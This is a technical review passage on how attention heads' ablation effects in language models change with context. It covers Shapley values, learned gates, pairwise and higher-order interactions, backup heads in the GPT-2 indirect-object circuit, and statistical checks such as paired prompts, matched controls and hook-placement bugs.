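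Copying a component's output can have a different effect from setting it to zero even if all contributions add exactly, so the gap between the two effects does not measure interaction. If a component contributes 5 to the score on one prompt and 3 on the other, copying its output changes the score by 2 and setting it to zero changes it by 5. The two operations also take place in different contexts, because copying is done in the run on the other prompt.

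Another test measured interaction directly by ablating one head and one MLP, each alone and both together. This was possible for three of the five prompt pairs. The joint effect differed from the sum of the individual effects by 7%, 12% and 33% of their combined size. All three figures come from zero ablation, so they do not show whether the interactions would remain with another replacement value.

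### Repeating the measurement with other values

A researcher can check whether a shift depends on the replacement value by measuring it again with zeros, means and resampled outputs, using the same replacement in both contexts each time. Zero ablation often produces larger effects, so the researcher should compare each shift with the head's effect under the same method.

Gong and colleagues came close to this test with the backup name-movers. They repeated their search with zero, mean, resample and Gaussian-noise replacements, keeping each one fixed whether or not the name-movers were working, and the ranking remained stable. However, the ranking does not depend on the direction of an effect, so its stability does not show that each head's shift kept its sign.

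Shifts in individual heads may be less stable across replacement values. When Gong and colleagues replaced the name-movers' outputs with zeros, the backups' average effect more than doubled. Vaidyanathan and colleagues instead used outputs from prompts with unrelated names, and found that the effects of three backups barely changed while that of head 11.2 rose by a large amount. These results may be compatible, because the studies used different prompts and an average can hide differences between heads. Measuring every backup with both replacements on the same prompts would show whether they are.

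A shift is better evidence that heads interact if it keeps its sign and rough size under several replacement values. A shift that appears only when the replacement value is zero may be an artefact, as in the example of g and h, but it can also be real if one head depends on the constant part of another's output. Replacing a head's output with its mean over prompts outside the task can help distinguish these cases, because this removes what the task prompts have in common without setting the output to zero.

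## Can one score describe a head across contexts?

Even with a fixed replacement value, each head in GPT-2 small has 2^143 possible contexts, one for each subset of the other 143 heads that could be ablated. Nobody can measure a head's effect in all of them, so researchers use summaries, which differ mainly in the contexts they include.

A head's effect in the intact model, e(h; M), is measured only in the largest context, and its effect when restored alone is measured only in the smallest, where every other head is ablated. The Shapley value averages the head's effects over contexts of every size. Learned gates come from a search for sets of heads that perform a task well. A range gives the head's lowest and highest effects over a stated set of contexts.

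### Three scores for the same backup head

Lloyd Shapley proposed the Shapley value in 1953 to divide a payoff among the members of a group. If all attention heads start ablated and are restored one at a time, the Shapley value of head h is the change in the score when h is restored, averaged over all possible orders. Because h comes at each position in equally many orders, the average gives the same total weight to every possible number of other working heads.

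The backup head b from the earlier three-head example shows how far the summaries can differ. It depends on the S-inhibition head s and overlaps with the name-mover head a.

| Order of restoring | Heads already working | Effect of b |
|---|---|---|
| s, a, b | s and a | 0.5 |
| a, s, b | s and a | 0.5 |
| s, b, a | s | 1.5 |
| a, b, s | a | 0 |
| b, s, a | none | 0 |
| b, a, s | none | 0 |

Head b has an effect of 0.5 in the intact model and 0 when it alone is restored. Across all contexts, its effect ranges from 0 to 1.5. Its Shapley value is 2.5/6, or about 0.42, although b does not have that effect in any context.

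The interaction terms give the same result. As *Diagnosing the Compositional Knowledge of Vision Language Models from a Game-Theoretic View* (2024) explains, the Shapley value divides each term equally among its members:

φ(h) = Σ m(T)/|T|, over all T that contain h.

A term enters the score only when the last of its heads is restored, and each of those heads is equally likely to be last. For b, the formula gives 1.5/2 − 1/3, again 0.42.

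The Shapley values of s, a and b are 1.42, 0.67 and 0.42. They sum to 2.5, the difference between the score with all heads working and the score with none. The three heads' effects sum to 4.0 when measured in the intact model and to 0 when each head is restored alone.

### Shapley head values stop at half the heads

In *Shapley Head Pruning*, Held and Yang (2022) estimated these values for the 144 heads of XLM-R, a multilingual language model. They had trained it further on English examples of two tasks: deciding whether one sentence follows from another, and labelling parts of speech. They wanted to find heads that lowered accuracy in other languages. A head's score was the average change in accuracy on 512 examples when its output was switched from zero to normal.

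An exact calculation would need 2^144 evaluations, so they sampled random orders for removing heads. They stopped following an order once fewer than half the heads remained, to give more weight to a head's effect when most of the network is present. They also stopped sampling a head once they were confident it was not harmful, which saves time but makes the sizes of the helpful heads' scores less certain.

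With the first shortcut, the scores are no longer full Shapley values and may not sum to the total. They also include no measurements from small circuits. In GPT-2 small, sampling would stop with 72 heads remaining, far more than the 26 in the IOI circuit.

Backup heads would be especially hard to detect. In a full Shapley average, a quarter of the orders ablate all three name-movers before the backup, since each of the four heads is equally likely to come last among them. Among measurements of the backup taken before the halfway point of an order, only about 3% have all three name-movers already ablated. A backup that has an effect only when the name-movers are ablated would therefore score close to zero.

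The shortcut matters less in Held and Yang's use of the scores. They removed every head whose score was confidently negative, at most 18 of the 144, so the pruned models were well within the range of sizes they had sampled. For Chinese, removing nine heads raised accuracy on the sentence-pair task from 73.5% to 77.2%, and removing 18 raised accuracy on parts of speech from 50.2% to 62.6%. They note that the same scores could be used to prune a model to any size, but with fewer than half the heads left, the ranking would be an extrapolation.

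Even a head's average score over contexts depends on the prompts. One head in XLM-R had a positive score for Swahili and a strongly negative one for the other 14 languages, although the test sentences were translations of each other.

Fekete and Bjerva (2024), in *Linguistically Grounded Analysis of Language Models using Shapley Head Values*, applied the same method, including the halfway rule, to BERT and RoBERTa. They scored all 144 heads in each model on 67 grammatical constructions, then grouped constructions that relied on similar heads. To check the groups, they ablated the ten highest-scoring heads for one construction and measured accuracy on the others. This left 134 heads working, so the check also provides little evidence about small circuits.

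### Gates fitted to all heads at once

In *Causal Head Gating*, Nam, Conklin and colleagues (2025) searched for useful contexts instead of sampling them at random. They multiplied each head's output by a gate between 0 and 1, then adjusted all the gates together to improve the model's predictions on a task, keeping its weights fixed. Starting from the resulting gate values, they fitted the gates twice more, once with slight pressure to open them and once with slight pressure to close them.

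| Role of the head | Gate under pressure to open | Gate under pressure to close |
|---|---|---|
| Facilitating | open | open |
| Interfering | closed | closed |
| Irrelevant | open | closed |

The facilitation score is the gate's value when the fitting pushes gates to close, so it depends on a small set of heads that is enough for the task. The interference score is 1 minus the gate's value when the fitting pushes gates to open, so it depends on a much fuller model. Neither score averages over other contexts or measures effect size. A gate of 0.9 means the fitting kept most of the head's output, but it doesn't show how much the task score would fall without that output.

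Nam and colleagues fitted gates ten times for each of four Llama 3 models on each of three tasks. On syntax questions, between 68% and 73% of a model's heads were facilitating in at least one run, but at most 1.5% were facilitating in all ten. Results were more consistent on mathematics, where 18% to 38% of heads were facilitating in every run.

Interchangeable heads would produce this pattern, because pressure to close the gates will leave only one of their gates open, and which one can vary between runs. A head can then look facilitating in one run and irrelevant in the next without having changed.

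Some heads changed from helpful to harmful. On syntax, 51% to 59% of heads were interfering in at least one run. These shares and the shares of facilitating heads add up to more than 100%, so at least 19% to 29% of heads, depending on the model, must have had both roles. A head can have both roles in a single run only if its gate is at least as open under pressure to close as under pressure to open, which Nam and colleagues report is rare. Most of the heads with both roles must therefore have changed role between runs.

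Nam and colleagues conclude that a head's role depends on which other heads are active, but some of the variation in roles could instead come from the fitting process. In their ablations, removing facilitating heads made the correct answer less likely and removing interfering heads made it more likely, which supports the labels. However, they started those ablations from the gates fitted under pressure to open, so the results do not show whether the labels hold in other contexts. Ablating the same head in two models with different fitted gates would test this more directly.

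Nam and colleagues used each head's highest facilitation score over 10 or 20 runs when they compared their scores with heads found by patching. An average would have obscured heads that were essential in only a few of the sufficient sets.

### An approximation from single heads and pairs

Bouchaffra (2026), in *A Game-Theoretic Free Energy Analysis of Higher-Order Synergy in Attention Heads*, simplifies the Shapley value by discarding every interaction among three or more heads:

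φ(h) ≈ m(h) + ½ Σ m(gh), over all other heads g.

If applied to ablation scores, this formula would use only contexts in which at most one other head works. Held and Yang's halfway rule excludes exactly those contexts. For backup head b, the approximation gives 0.75 instead of 0.42 because it leaves out the overlap between a and b.

The score is also not a true average, because one of its weights is negative. For a head in a 12-head layer of GPT-2, each of the 11 contexts with one other working head has a weight of ½, and the context where the head is restored alone has a weight of −4.5. The score extrapolates from these contexts to the full layer, on the assumption that interactions among three or more heads do not matter.

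Bouchaffra's scores measure the entropy of heads' attention patterns on 500 maths problems, not the effects of ablation. Entropy here means how unpredictable it is which tokens a head attends to most. The pair term is the mutual information between two heads, or how much one head's pattern reveals about the other's. The score adds this term, although the inversion formula in the same paper gives it a negative sign. Overlap with other heads therefore raises a head's importance, whereas the formula would lower it.

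The estimates also can't show whether the heads in BERT's first layer overlap. Nearly all pairs there had mutual information of about 6.215, which Bouchaffra interprets as uniform redundancy. But 6.215 is also the natural logarithm of 500, the value the calculation gives for 500 problems whenever each one produces a different attention pattern, even if the two heads are unrelated. A larger sample would be needed to distinguish overlapping heads from unrelated ones.

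Pruning the lowest-scoring 20% of heads in GPT-2 raised perplexity, a measure of prediction error, from 28.4 to 33.4, while pruning the same share at random raised it to about 38.0. When the share was about 12% or less, random pruning was sometimes better. These results support using the score as a rough guide to pruning, but not as an estimate of a head's average effect.

### Every combination of ten IOI heads

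Aghilar and colleagues studied ten IOI heads, few enough to measure all 1,024 combinations without sampling or approximation. This gave them each head's effect in 512 contexts. They mean-ablated heads using 30 sentences with three unrelated names, scored each combination on 30 ordinary IOI prompts, and repeated everything with five samples of prompts.

Three quantities are reported for each head. Uniqueness, U, is the head's lowest effect in any context. Redundancy, R, is its effect with the other nine heads ablated minus its lowest effect. Synergy, S, is its highest effect minus its effect with the other nine ablated. The highest effect is therefore U + R + S.

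| Head | Role | Lowest effect | Effect with the other nine ablated | Highest effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9 | Name-mover | −0.271 | −0.052 | 0.534 |
| 9.6 | Name-mover | −1.214 | 0.153 | 0.191 |
| 10.0 | Name-mover | −0.245 | −0.235 | 0.783 |
| 7.3 | S-inhibition | 0.135 | 0.222 | 0.652 |
| 7.9 | S-inhibition | 0.366 | 0.457 | 1.130 |
| 8.6 | S-inhibition | 0.320 | 0.467 | 1.815 |
| 8.10 | S-inhibition | 0.274 | 0.422 | 1.270 |
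| 5.5 | Induction | 0.222 | 0.369 | 1.508 |
| 3.0 | Duplicate-token | 0.156 | 0.320 | 1.116 |
| 4.11 | Previous-token | −0.041 | −0.020 | 0.441 |

Six heads help in every context, but the size of their effects varies. For example, head 8.6's highest effect is almost six times its lowest. The other four heads, including all three name-movers, help in some contexts and do harm in others. Head 10.0's effect ranges from −0.245 to 0.783, so it can't be described as helpful without naming the context.

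Name-mover heads 9.9 and 10.0 do not help when the other nine heads are ablated. This fits their dependence on the four S-inhibition heads, which are all ablated in that context.

The wide ranges in the table come from ablating at most nine other heads out of 144, so these contexts are all close to the intact model. The 134 heads outside the list appear to have stayed on throughout. When Aghilar and colleagues extended the list to 26 heads, the effect measured with all the others ablated changed from −0.052 to −0.525 for head 9.9 and from 0.467 to 0.017 for head 8.6. These effects would not have changed if the heads outside the original list had already been ablated.

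### Two claims that the numbers do not support

Aghilar and colleagues conclude that what they call first-order patching almost entirely misses heads 10.0, 9.9 and 4.11. Their single-head score is the effect of restoring one head while the other nine stay ablated, whereas single-head ablation usually starts from the intact model. Vaidyanathan and colleagues started from the intact model in their noising experiment, and all three heads ranked among the top 12 of 144. The two studies used different replacement values, but the results do not support the claim that ordinary ablation misses these heads.

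Aghilar and colleagues also report a perfect rank correlation between their single-head score and patching. The two are the same quantity by definition, as they acknowledge, so the correlation is not independent evidence for the method.

The second claim, made in an appendix caption, is that redundancy dominates in pairs of heads with the same role. The accompanying text presents this as a successful prediction. But in the table beneath the caption, synergy exceeds redundancy for both roles (0.272 against 0.165 for name-movers, and 0.200 against 0.039 for S-inhibition heads). The main text correctly describes the S-inhibition pairs as mildly dominated by synergy.

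With 26 heads, the balance reverses for name-movers, and redundancy (0.236) exceeds synergy (0.203). This may be partly because the analysis counts head 10.10 as a name-mover, while Wang and colleagues classed it as a backup. The 26-head list also differs from their circuit in three other heads.

In the extension, restoring either negative name-mover with the other 25 heads ablated raised the logit difference, by 1.052 for 10.7 and 1.169 for 11.10. Both heads lower the logit difference in the intact model. Copy suppression could explain the reversal if the remaining heads favour "John".

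Ranges from the longer list are less reliable at the extremes, because Aghilar and colleagues presumably could not measure every combination of 26 heads. The lowest reported effect of head 9.6 rises from −1.214 in the ten-head experiment to −1.061 with the longer list. Adding heads to the list should never raise the true minimum, since every context from the ten-head experiment is still available with the 16 added heads left on. Either the search missed the context with the lowest effect or the prompts differed.

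### What pair scores miss in a three-way XOR

Aghilar and colleagues prove that scores for pairs can fail when three components interact. Their example has three inputs, each 0 or 1 with equal probability. The output is 1 if an odd number of inputs are 1, and 0 otherwise. Ablating an input replaces it with a random bit.

If one input is random, the output is equally likely to be 0 or 1, whatever the other two are. The expected output is therefore ½ unless all three inputs are fixed. The terms for single inputs and pairs are zero, and the term for the three inputs together is the true output minus ½, which is either +½ or −½.

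Some pair scores, such as the Shapley-Taylor index, include only the pair's own term. They give 0 for every pair here, so they miss the interaction. Others, such as the Shapley interaction index, average a pair's interaction over contexts. The third input is present in half of those contexts, so each pair scores +¼ or −¼. A reader could easily mistake this for an ordinary interaction between two inputs.

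The lowest and highest effects do reflect the interaction. Each input reduces the squared error by ½ when the other two are known and by 0 otherwise. Each input's uniqueness and redundancy are 0, and its synergy is ½.

The proof depends on the exact balance of XOR, and Aghilar and colleagues state that it is not a general impossibility result. It shows a limit of measuring only pairwise interactions, since a full set of interaction terms would include the three-way term and describe the example exactly. The U, R and S scores also do not show whether a head depends on one partner or two, because each input to an ordinary two-way AND gate worth ½ has the same three scores as a head in the example.

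Tests on trained networks exaggerate the practical difference. Aghilar and colleagues report that their measures recovered about 411 times as much signal as the Shapley interaction index on the XOR task, but the theorem implies a ratio of only 2 (½ to ¼). Positive and negative values of the index probably cancelled when averaged over inputs, leaving the ratio's denominator close to zero.

### An average or a range?

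Shapley values are useful for dividing a model's total score among its heads. The shares add up to the total, heads are directly comparable, and sampling takes a manageable amount of compute. In GPT-2 small, one random order of heads gives one measurement per head and takes 145 evaluations on the prompt set, the same number as ablating every head once in the intact model. A stable estimate requires many orders, but errors in individual measurements tend to cancel in the average.

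A range lacks these advantages. The lowest and highest effects of different heads have no meaningful sum, and sampling can miss the contexts that produce them. Noise also affects extremes more than averages, since the lowest of 512 noisy measurements will tend to be too low. Ranges for different lists of heads are not comparable, because a longer list adds contexts, which can widen the true range but never narrow it. For example, head 9.9's highest effect rises from 0.534 with ten heads on the list to 2.035 with 26.

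The Shapley value is an average, so it cannot show whether a head's effect carries over to a smaller circuit. A head with an effect of 0.4 in every circuit can have the same Shapley value as a head with an effect of −1 in some circuits and 1.8 in others, even though keeping the second head could harm some circuits. The average also depends on a choice of weights. The Shapley value gives every circuit size equal weight, which is reasonable for dividing credit, but there is no reason to expect the result to match the head's effect in the circuit a researcher plans to use.

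The range is therefore the better summary for predicting behaviour in a reduced model, provided it covers contexts similar to that model. If the researcher has already chosen the circuit, measuring the head's effect in that circuit is better than using either summary. The lowest and highest values don't show how common each effect is. Head 10.0 might be harmful in half of its 512 contexts or in only a few, and reporting the median and the share of negative effects would distinguish the two cases without new measurements.

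## How should a context effect be tested?

A researcher who has already chosen a circuit can measure a head's effect in that circuit and in the intact model, and take the difference. But faulty ablation code or an unsuitable score can also produce a difference that has nothing to do with context. A careful test has six steps.

1. Fix the behaviour, the prompts and the score.
2. Name the two contexts, the heads to test and the smallest shift that would matter, before looking at any results.
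3. Measure each head in both contexts, on the same prompts and with the same replacement values.
4. Calculate the shift for each prompt, then average over prompts.
5. Compare the result with the shifts of control heads and with the shifts that follow from ablating control sets.
6. Repeat the test on new prompts and with another kind of replacement value.

Naming the contexts before looking at the results matters because there are so many to choose from. A head in GPT-2 small has 143 possible partners. Even if it interacted with none of them, about seven of its 143 pairwise shifts would have a 95% interval that excluded zero, and a researcher who chose the contexts afterwards could report those shifts as context effects.

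### Four runs for one pair of heads

In the earlier example with name-mover a and backup b, the score is 2.5 with both heads working, 2.0 without b, 1.5 without a and 0 without either. Removing b therefore lowers the score by 0.5 when a is working and by 1.5 when a is ablated, so the shift in b's effect is 1.5 − 0.5 = 1.0.

In a real test, every prompt i has its own four scores and therefore its own shift:

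d_i = [v_i(a ablated) − v_i(both ablated)] − [v_i(none ablated) − v_i(b ablated)].

Suppose 200 prompts give an average shift of 1.0 with a standard deviation of 1.4. The standard error is 1.4/√200, or 0.099, so the 95% interval is 1.0 ± 1.96 × 0.099, or about 0.81 to 1.19. A standard deviation of this size is realistic for large interactions. Vaidvanathan and colleagues report an interval of ±0.08 for the interaction between the IOI circuit and the other 118 heads on 1,000 prompt pairs, which implies a standard deviation of about 1.3.

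The average does not show how the shift varies across prompts. A shift of 1.0 on every prompt has the same mean as a shift of 2.0 on half of them and 0 on the rest. *Inside VLM Chart Reading* (2026), a patching study of models that read bar charts, reports the share of cases with a positive difference along with the average difference. If the 200 shifts in the example followed a normal distribution, about 76% of them would be positive.

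Reporting the shift in units of the score is also safer than reporting it as a ratio. Shreyas and colleagues divided each interaction by the sum of the separate damages, but based their conclusion on the undivided figure because the ratio is unstable. When the separate damages are small or have opposite signs, their sum can be close to zero, and a trivial interaction then becomes a very large percentage. They also declined to interpret interactions of up to 0.36 in their other models because they had not replicated those results.

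### Why the prompts and replacements should match

Some prompts give a head more to do than others, and this variation can swamp a shift. Using the same prompts in both contexts removes part of it. If e1 and e2 are a head's effects on a prompt in the two contexts, the variance of the shift is

Var(e2 − e1) = Var(e1) + Var(e2) − 2Cov(e1, e2).

Suppose each effect has a standard deviation of 1.4 and the two have a correlation of 0.5. Their difference then also has a standard deviation of 1.4. Using a separate set of 200 prompts for each context removes the covariance term and widens the interval from ±0.19 to ±0.27. Restoring ±0.19 would take twice as many prompts in each context. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) and *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) recommend pairing for the same reason when two models answer the same questions, and both call the gain free.

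Pairing may widen the interval for backup heads. This happens if a backup head takes over mainly on the prompts where it contributed least before, which makes the covariance between its effects in the two contexts negative. Pairing is still worth doing, because the shift on an individual prompt can't be measured without it.

Resample ablation adds noise because the replacement comes from a randomly chosen prompt. If b receives different random outputs in the two contexts, the difference between them ends up in the measured shift. Storing one replacement per head and prompt, and reusing it in every run that ablates that head, prevents this. In mean ablation, all the test prompts share the same estimated mean, so adding more test prompts does not reduce the error in it. Recomputing the mean from a different reference sample shows how large that error is.

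Prompts built from shared templates carry less information than the same number of independent prompts. Wang and colleagues used 15 templates, so 200 prompts would give about 13 from each. Even a correlation of 0.2 between shifts from the same template would make the variance of the average about 3.5 times as large and widen the interval in the example to roughly 0.64 to 1.36. "Adding Error Bars to Evals" describes clustered standard errors, which account for this correlation.

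### A hook in the wrong place

Researchers ablate heads with hooks, pieces of code that intercept a value while the model runs. Huang (2026) shows in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* that a hook can easily ablate the wrong thing.

Each of the 12 heads in a GPT-2 small layer produces 64 numbers. The attention block joins them into a list of 768, multiplies it by the output matrix W_O, and returns another list of 768, which the model adds to the residual stream. To ablate head 3, the hook has to set that head's 64 numbers to zero before the multiplication. The faulty hook set 64 of the returned numbers to zero instead. Both lists have the same length, so the code runs without an error and the model's output changes, as expected. But each returned number contains contributions from all 12 heads, so the hook deleted a slice of every head's output and left most of head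 3's output in place.

Huang did not invent the mistake for the paper. It was in an existing implementation that nobody had audited.

To see how much it matters, Huang measured all 144 heads both ways on a copying task. The model saw four random words, then the first three again, and was scored on the log-probability it gave the fourth. Across heads, the effects from the two hooks had a correlation of 0.057, and the two lists of the five most important heads did not overlap. On DistilGPT2, a smaller relative of the model, the correlation was 0.001, and the lists again did not overlap.

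Huang's code includes tests that catch the error. They check that the hook zeroes the requested head's numbers, that it leaves all other numbers entering W_O unchanged, and that removing it restores the original output. A four-run test also needs to check that the run meant to ablate both heads does so. If the second hook overwrites the first when two heads share a layer, the joint damage will equal the damage from ablating one head, which is the pattern in Rai and Ganguly's same-layer pairs.

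### Scores that cannot move

GPT-2 small got none of Huang's 200 addition problems right, so no ablation could lower its accuracy. On the copying task it was right 99.5% of the time, but ablating a head could make the model much less confident without changing any answer. The log-probability of the right answer could still change on both tasks. It averaged −7.44 on addition and −0.83 on copying (natural log).

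A floor on the score can make a head's effect seem to depend on context when it doesn't. If ablating head a already brings accuracy to zero, ablating head b as well cannot lower it, so b's effect seems to depend on a. The score therefore needs room to fall both in the intact model and after a is ablated.

Mishra (2026), in *The Fragility of Reasoning-Importance Attribution for Pruning Language Models*, removed heads from four reasoning models and tested them on school maths problems. Accuracy stayed near its original level for a while, then fell steeply. Mishra compared two ways of ranking heads in a model only if at least one tested number of removed heads left accuracy between 25% and 50% of the original. The two smaller models failed this condition at first because each step removed too many heads, so no test landed in that range. They met it when Mishra removed one head at a time.

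Continuous scores can saturate too. Mishra's models wrote out their reasoning before answering, and the reasoning usually stated the answer, so the loss on the final answer was between 0.00009 and 0.0036. That leaves almost nothing for an ablation to change. When Mishra pruned the two smaller models, ranking heads by that loss instead of the loss on the reasoning lowered accuracy by a further 28 and 32 percentage points.

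A score can also change for reasons other than the effect being tested. Xu (2026), in *Closure-Validated Circuit Discovery in Attention Heads*, grouped heads whose attention becomes focused on the same inputs, then ablated each group and recorded loss, accuracy and the correct token's logit. Ablating nine heads in Pythia 1B lowered that logit by 3.00 but raised the loss by only 0.05. Xu infers that the heads matter for the specific answer while later layers rebuild the rest of the output, and recommends the correct token's logit as the main score.

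Most of the 3.00 fall in the correct token's logit was shared by the competing tokens. The loss is the log of the summed exponentials of all logits, minus the correct token's logit, so for the loss to rise by only 0.05, the first term must have fallen by 2.95. Lowering every logit by the same amount doesn't change a model's predictions, so the fall in accuracy from 27.9% to 21.1% is better evidence that the nine heads matter. The logit difference between the two names avoids this problem, because an equal change in both logits cancels.

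### Matched controls

Huang split the 200 copying prompts into two halves, picked the five heads with the largest effects on the first half, and measured them on the second. Using separate prompts guards against selection bias, because the largest effects in a noisy set of measurements are usually overestimates. Huang compared the chosen heads with 1,000 random sets of five heads, and with another 1,000 sets that had the same number of heads from each layer but included none of the chosen heads.

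| Heads | Average effect on the second half |
|---|---|
| Chosen five | 0.412 |
| Random sets | 0.029 |
| Sets from the same layers | 0.051 |

The chosen five heads had a larger effect on copying than any of the random sets, and the effect replicates, but it may not be specific to copying. The same five heads had an average effect of about 0.27 on addition, two-thirds as large as on copying. The difference between the two tasks was 0.139, with a p-value of 0.078 when compared with the differences for random sets. Huang had committed in advance to one larger run with 500 prompts per task, in which the difference shrank to 0.056 and the p-value rose to 0.274.

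On DistilGPT2 the advantage was 0.492, with a p-value of 0.001. So the claim that the chosen heads are specific to copying holds in one model and fails in a closely related one. Huang used only zero ablation and one way of splitting the prompts. The paper also has no joint ablations, since each figure in the table averages five separate effects in the intact model, so it supports the checks but does not measure a context shift.

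A context test needs controls for both a and b. The first is a set of other heads from the same layer as b. If their effects also rise by about 1.0 when a is ablated, the rise in b's effect is not evidence that b in particular is a backup. The second is a set of other heads to ablate in place of a, chosen to do similar damage, as Gong and colleagues did with their 16 matched sets. A researcher who has measured all the heads in both contexts can draw the first control from the measured shifts without further experiments.

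Using too few controls can leave a result inconclusive. Xu compared each group with only five random ones, so even a group that beat all five would have a p-value of 1/6 by the method Huang used. Mishra ablated a single head in a 7-billion-parameter model and saw accuracy fall from 68.8% to 1.4%, but ablating one of the three random early heads used for comparison also lowered accuracy by 45 points. Mishra draws no conclusion from the result and suggests using 10 to 20 random heads for each range of layers.

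The number of standard deviations between an effect and its controls is not a good measure of the effect's size. In OLMo 1B, one of Xu's groups raised the loss by 1.44 on ordinary text, which was 36 standard deviations above its controls. Another raised it by 1.85 on artificial sequences, but was only 1.8 standard deviations above its controls. The first figure was so high because that group's controls happened to agree closely with each other.

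The effect also has to be in the right direction. In OLMoE, a model that sends each token through a few of many specialised sub-networks, a group of 22 heads passed a statistical test for shared activity. But ablating them improved the model's predictions more than ablating random heads did.

### Correlating effects across contexts

To compare many heads at once, a researcher can measure each head's effect in both contexts and correlate the two lists. A correlation of 0.6 is hard to interpret alone because measurement noise lowers it even if the context makes no difference. It needs to be compared with the correlation between repeated measurements within each context.

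Split the prompts into halves A and B, and correlate the heads' effects on A with their effects on B within the same context. Call the results r1 for the first context and r2 for the second. If context made no difference, the correlation between contexts would be about √(r1 × r2), which serves as a ceiling. With r1 = 0.95 and r2 = 0.80, the ceiling is 0.87. A cross-context correlation of 0.85 would then be no evidence of a change, while 0.50 would be good evidence. (The formula is exact for ordinary correlations under simple assumptions about noise and approximate for rank correlations.)

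The cross-context correlation also has to use different halves of the prompts, with half A in one context and half B in the other. If both contexts use the same prompts, the two lists of effects share prompt-specific noise, which can raise the correlation above the ceiling. Shared prompts are an advantage, however, when measuring a single head's shift.

In Huang's experiment, the rank correlation between two halves of only 100 prompts each was 0.974 over all 144 heads. If effects in a second context were equally reliable, a correlation of 0.8 between the contexts would point to a real change. Reliability can be far lower elsewhere. Mishra found a split-half correlation of 0.059 for single neurons in a small reasoning model, and 0.781 for groups of 100. A ranking of those single neurons would not match any other ranking, even one from a second measurement of the same neurons.

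Mishra also shows how the comparison can overturn a finding. One ranking scored heads by their importance to reasoning, and another subtracted their importance to other text to try to isolate heads specific to reasoning. The two lists of top heads disagreed, but only 0.97 to 1.08 times as much as two versions of the second ranking computed on separate halves of the data, so there was no sign that the two rankings measured different things.

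Even a correlation well below its ceiling leaves out much of the information a report should include. Vaidvanathan and colleagues measured four IOI heads with the three name-movers working and again with the name-movers ablated, and their results show what else to report.

| Head | Effect with name-movers working | Effect with name-movers ablated | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10.10 (backup) | 0.11 | 0.09 to 0.13 | at most 0.02 either way |
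| 10.2 (backup) | 0.05 | 0.31 | 0.26 |
| 11.2 (backup) | −0.36 | 0.24 | 0.60 |
| 10.7 (negative) | −1.25 | 0.27 | 1.52 |

Two of the four heads' effects change sign, including that of negative name-mover 10.7, which becomes helpful. The average size of the shift is about 0.6. Head 10.10 falls from first to last in the ranking because the others overtake it, although its effect hardly changes. These heads are included because they differ, so they are not a representative sample of all 144.

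The three measures can disagree. If every effect halved, the ranks and signs would stay the same, but a forecast of the damage based on the original effects would be off by a factor of two. If most heads had effects near zero, noise could reorder them even if nothing important had changed. Noise could also flip their signs, so a change of sign should count only when the head's interval excludes zero in both contexts.

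### What each design costs and can miss

The costs below count how many times the model has to process the whole prompt set.

| Design | Example | Evaluations | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| One pair | two heads | 4 | every other partner |
| All pairs | 26 heads | 352 | interactions of three or more heads |
| Removal in graded steps | 26 heads at five sizes | 135 | effects that depend on the order of removal |
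| Full enumeration | 10 heads | 1,024 | the influence of heads left off the list |
| Sampled subsets | 96 heads | up to 5,000 | rare contexts and some complex interactions |
| Gradient approximation | all heads | about 3 passes | dormant backups |

Ablating heads in pairs takes the least compute of any way to find which heads are responsible for a shift. Vaidvanathan and colleagues tested all 36 pairs of an S-inhibition head with a previous-token, duplicate-token or induction head. In every pair, ablating one head made the other less useful, as expected in a chain. They also found that ablating S-inhibition head 8.6 halves the harm done by each negative name-mover, from −1.25 to −0.62 for 10.7 and from −0.83 to −0.41 for 11.10. The sign of a head's interaction with the rest of the model as a whole would not have shown this, because it is positive for both induction heads and negative name-movers.

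Ablating the other heads in steps shows where an effect changes between two contexts. A researcher might measure the 26 IOI heads in the intact model, then with 30, 60, 90 and all 118 of the other heads ablated. If a head's effect jumps between 60 and 90, the cause is probably among the 30 heads ablated in that step, perhaps together with some ablated earlier. Reversing the order of ablation would help separate these possibilities. Testing every subset of heads avoids the question of order, but the number of runs doubles with each added head, and Aghilar and colleagues' ten-head experiment is near the practical limit for large prompt sets.

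In *ProxySPEX*, Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) ablated random subsets of the 96 heads in three layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and recorded accuracy on history questions. They fitted decision trees to the results and used them to identify the most important interactions between heads. When they used these interactions to choose which heads to keep, the pruned model performed better on held-out questions than when they used a linear model that ignored interactions. This was true in early, middle and late layers. The result is direct evidence that context matters when choosing which heads to keep.

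Two features of the design limit what it can show about a small circuit. A subset drawn uniformly from 96 heads nearly always leaves between 38 and 58 working, so the method would have to extrapolate to a circuit that keeps five. The decision trees also work best when a large interaction comes with smaller ones among the same heads. Butler and colleagues found that pattern in interactions among input words and image patches, and their simulations show that the trees do badly without it. An interaction like the three-way XOR, which has no pairwise interactions, would therefore be hard to find. Some of the measured interactions may also be floor or ceiling effects, because the score was accuracy.

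A sampling method that needs fewer evaluations gives each head one fixed number, so it leaves out interactions and cannot detect a context shift. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* reports that this method, using 300 evaluations across all 1,024 heads, found five maths heads about as good as those that ProxySPEX found with 500 evaluations in three layers. But ProxySPEX normally uses ten times as many evaluations as it did here, so the comparison is weak evidence on whether interactions matter.

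Gradient approximations are fast because a single backward pass scores every connection in the model. On the IOI task, *CircuitKIT* (2026) reports 66 seconds for a gradient method and 3,322 seconds for ACDC's step-by-step search, including the time to evaluate the result. The drawback is that a gradient measures the effect of a tiny change to one thing while everything else stays fixed.

Edin, Christensen and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation*, show how this fails inside a single attention head. Suppose the head gives weights of 0.5, 0.5 and 0 to three positions, and the values there are 1, 1 and 0. Its output is 1. Removing either of the first two positions moves the weight to the other, and the output is still 1. Removing both brings it to 0. The positions form an OR pair, and the gradient has the same blind spot.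 If w_j is the weight on position j and c_j is the change in the model's output per unit of that weight, the gradient for the attention score u_j behind the weight is

∂z/∂u_j = w_j Σ_k w_k (c_j − c_k).

When the positions that receive nearly all the weight have the same c, the differences vanish and so does the gradient, even if the head as a whole matters a lot.

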